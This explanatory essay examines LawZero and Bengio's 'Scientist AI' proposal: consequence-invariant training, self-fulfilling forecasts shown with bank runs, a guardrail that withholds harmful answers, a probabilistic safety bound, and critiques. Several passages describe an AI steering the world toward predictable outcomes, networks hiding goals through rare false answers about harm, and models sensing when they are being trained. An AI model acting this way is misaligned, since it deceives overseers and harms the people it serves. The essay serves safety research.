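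The symmetry restricts how the predictor can steer the marker. A consequence-invariant predictor that announces 0.7 when the marker is at −3 must announce 0.3 when it is at 3. It therefore cannot steer the marker towards 5, because that would require announcing more than 0.5 at both positions. It can still steer towards 0, because the announcements needed for that satisfy the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. They apply the condition to the training process rather than to the trained Predictor, whose errors will rarely be perfectly symmetrical. How the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban is still an open question.

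### Two accurate forecasts of a bank run

In performative prediction, announcing a prediction changes the chance of the event, which raises a problem that better training cannot solve. Suppose depositors trust the Predictor. If the Predictor announces a probability above 0.5 for a run on their bank, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of a run is 0.9. Otherwise the chance is 0.1. The Predictor would therefore be accurate whether it announced 0.9 or 0.1.

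| Announced probability | Chance of a run after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Announcing 0.1 and announcing 0.9 are both perfectly accurate, and they have the same expected error under squared loss and log loss. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even though announcing 0.9 makes a run nine times as likely.

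If announcing a 0.99 chance of a run caused a panic that raised the actual chance to 0.99, the forecast's expected squared error would be 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1. Training that rewarded accuracy after release would favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. Bengio described an extreme version to 80,000 Hours, in which an AI rewarded for its future accuracy gets people to kill each other because the world would then be simpler to predict.

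In Abram Demski's 2019 LessWrong story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", the staff of a company building a prediction machine argue over whether a machine that only predicts could end up manipulating people. One worry is that a search for accurate predictions may in effect be a search for self-fulfilling ones. Another is that parts of the machine might behave like traders in a prediction market, who can profit by betting on an event and then bringing it about.

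Consequence-invariant training is a good answer to the worry about self-fulfilling predictions, because the Predictor is not scored on whether the run happened and so gains nothing by causing one. But this does not settle which forecast to announce, so LawZero's design puts the announcement into the question, as in "If the system announced 0.9, how likely would a run be?" Each such question has a single answer. The Scaffold then looks for announcements that match the Predictor's answer to the corresponding question, and in this case finds both 0.1 and 0.9.

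Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose between the forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit, and they allow it to prefer the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. If the designers have listed bank runs as a harm, the Scaffold will announce 0.1. The choice still depends on the designers' preference that banks survive, but a regulator can read that preference in the code.

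The alternative is to choose without regard to outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, for example, picking the answer that commits the least about the future. That rule doesn't help here, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from even odds. A coin toss would choose between them without favouring anyone, but the chance of a run would then be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Depositors would be much better off with a choice biased towards 0.1.

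Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Suppose a central bank steps in only when the announced probability of a run is above 0.5, and that the chance of a run is 0.1 if it steps in and 0.9 otherwise. Bengio and colleagues say that the Scaffold can then choose a forecast that comes close to minimising the gap between the announced probability and the resulting one. The smallest gap is 0.4, from announcing 0.5, which leaves the chance of a run at 0.9. Announcing 0.51 would increase the gap to 0.41 but reduce the chance of a run to 0.1. A Scaffold that chose forecasts only for accuracy would announce 0.5, leaving a run likely, because the error is one percentage point smaller.

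Bank runs are an easy case for auditing because nearly everyone wants to prevent them. Bengio's own example is harder. In it, people vote for whichever candidate the AI predicts will win. Any rule for choosing the "safer" winner would favour somebody's politics, though if the rule is explicit, the losing side can at least challenge it.

The Scaffold could also decline to answer. But if depositors know that it withholds alarming forecasts, its silence may alarm them too. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is itself risky need separate analysis.

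### Where the designers' interests go

Before the Scaffold releases any answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail to compare the risk of harm with and without that answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk in log-odds. If the risk without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, or an increase of about 3.7 in log-odds.

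The designers have to decide what counts as harm and how much added risk to accept. Bengio regards the limit on risk as a choice for society. He also plans to build agents from the Predictor, using code that queries it for the probability that each possible action would achieve a user's goal without causing harm. Only the Predictor is supposed to be disinterested; an agent built from it would have goals, though people would have stated them openly.

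Out of an interest in safety, Bengio and colleagues also require that a minimum share of the Predictor's training questions be about harm. Unlike the forager's doubled penalty, this requirement leaves the posterior as the best-scoring answer to every question. But a network of limited size will probably become more accurate about harm and less accurate about other things, so the designers' interest still influences where it makes errors.

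### What the safety bound proves

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior, which Bengio and colleagues prove meets their symmetry condition. Real training stops short of this and might produce a dangerous Predictor on the way. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after the guardrail has withheld some, raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers at all. Their main theorem is

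P(the trained Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The two factors are defined by sorting all the networks that training might start from into bands with nearly the same training loss. *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. Training then makes some networks in a band more likely than others, and *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger this can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

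If at most one network in a million is dangerous in each band, and training makes that fraction at most 100 times larger, then the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in 10,000, whichever band it ends up in. The proof averages this limit over the bands. It is short and correct, but it is reassuring only if both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but have not proved it, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

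Bengio and colleagues illustrate the case for a small *R*_shell with a Predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful messages to each, and the Predictor would have to mistakenly approve all 10,000. If 1% of the networks in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. They note that the theorem does not assume independence.

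The example does depend on it, however. Suppose that one network in 1,000 treats all flattery as harmless, and that this error alone makes it approve every message. Then at least one network in 1,000 is dangerous, no matter how many messages the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related weakness in an appendix, saying that dangerous networks may not be rare if the training loss barely penalises the errors that lead to harm.

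Even if dangerous predictors are rare at the start of training, training could still produce one. Bengio has compared them to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing well throughout. Yet Go programs that started from random play have learned to beat the best humans, because their training rewarded winning. The argument therefore also requires *C*_bad to be small.

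Consequence-invariant training helps with this because, unlike reinforcement learning, it never rewards a network for causing harm. But the dangerous fraction could still grow by accident, if whatever makes a network accurate also makes it underestimate certain harms. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by checking whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, also predict which networks in a band are dangerous. They also suggest searching the bands for dangerous networks, which could refute the claim that such networks are rare if it found many, but could not prove the claim.

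Danger in the theorem is measured by the posterior's estimate of harm, so any hazard not evident in the data is left out. The wider safety argument also rests on the assumption that the posterior would be safe to deploy behind the guardrail, which checking each answer separately does not establish. If 1,000 answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm and the effects accumulated, together they would multiply the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

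The argument also depends on the assumption that the prior and the dataset are neutral, but no prior is universal, and data that is neutral about one question can be slanted about another. Bengio and colleagues think it would be hard to select data that makes the posterior steer its users towards some outcome, and very unlikely that this would happen by accident. They leave deliberate attempts out of their analysis. If someone built an interest into the prior, better training would make the Predictor reproduce that interest more faithfully.

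LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, is suitably cautious in describing the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network might develop a goal of its own even if nobody rewarded it for having one. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to reveal its plan in the Explainer's statements or else keep giving coordinated wrong answers about harm, which would raise its training loss. They add that the bound applies whatever the source of the errors. This reply is only as strong as the case that both factors are small. A network that gave false answers to only a few well-chosen, rare questions would raise its loss very little.

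The network might also contain knowledge that its output never expresses. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. People can ask about the Predictor's latent variables directly because those variables are sentences, but knowledge that no sentence expresses could remain hidden in the network.

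In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that safety doesn't require a full solution. With enough data and computation, the system might output "unknown" for a question it could have answered, but it would not give a false answer with confidence. People could then refuse any action that the system did not confidently rate as safe.

The 2026 paper makes a related claim precise. For a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. Every such failure is an error of more than 0.05, so failures must become rare if the Predictor's errors shrink towards zero on nearly all the questions people ask it. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the errors shrink in this way.

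It also leaves open how much computation is enough. Because nobody can compute the posterior exactly, critics may doubt any safety case based on approximating it. Bengio and colleagues answer that a poor approximation gives the Predictor no incentive to influence the world, and that the guardrail can allow for errors with wider safety margins and more refusals. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of hidden goals, but it helps less with ordinary mistakes, because a network that approximates the posterior badly may also produce poor estimates of its uncertainty.

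### Learning from people without copying them

The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which predates the July 2026 paper, argues that it would be hard to train such a system without human writing, but that training on human writing produces an AI that can play a malicious character.

LawZero's answer is contextualisation, meaning that the Predictor should treat a threat in a novel as evidence about the novelist and should not learn to make threats. But the Predictor could still be used to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues claim that an accurate Predictor would retain enough information to predict the next word of a text as a language model does, so someone could recreate a human character by repeatedly asking what that person would write next. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public users to questions in factual syntax and forbid questions about how agents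 would behave. Part of the protection then comes from controlling the questions rather than from limits on what the Predictor has learned.

The same post objects that answers can be dangerous even if the Predictor has no goals. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building an AI agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such plans if the designers' definition of harm covers them and the Predictor foresees the result. The safety theorem does not cover misuse by people.

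The post's strongest objection is that a learner cannot find the right causal model by observation alone, and must also make causal assumptions or act. Suppose that people who eat red caps are often ill the next day. The mushrooms might be poisonous, or people who already feel unwell might eat them as a remedy. Feeding red caps to a random half of the village would settle the question, but the Predictor cannot do that. One commenter replied that some helpful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects. The post's author thought that this would not help the system much.

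Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. This works if somebody has already run the right experiment. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that a disinterested system can discover causes alone than against the claim that it can understand them. Human interests would also still partly determine which causal questions the Predictor can answer, because people decide which experiments to run.

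### What LawZero has tested

The available experiments provide little evidence about whether the design works. LawZero lists a study of language models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one of several sentences, then asked the model which sentence was affected. All the models could detect and locate the disturbance, often perfectly. Since engineers sometimes add similar disturbances during training, a model might use them to tell when it is being trained. The study is relevant to AI safety in general, but it does not test contextualisation or consequence-invariant training.

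Bengio described two other relevant experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same material. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether it becomes less deceptive as the fine-tuning continues. The second experiment would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would not apply because they require training from scratch.

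Any loss of ability has already proved awkward to measure. Bengio said most of the openly available models his team had tried did worse on standard tests after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects their makers had trained them to do well on those tests. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the Scientist AI as something researchers were building.

### Disinterest as a choice

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the partiality of human science is a condition of responsibility, not a defect. They cite Donna Haraway and Helen Longino, who argued that inquirers become more objective by acknowledging the position they start from. Fornasiere and colleagues want a disinterested machine because they are not yet sure AI can handle that kind of responsibility.

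LawZero likewise says that its training should produce neither a flatterer nor a schemer, but will not produce a saint. The Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. It would not care about settling scientific questions either. If two theories fitted its data equally well, it would average their predictions instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them, and people would have to judge whether the question was worth settling.
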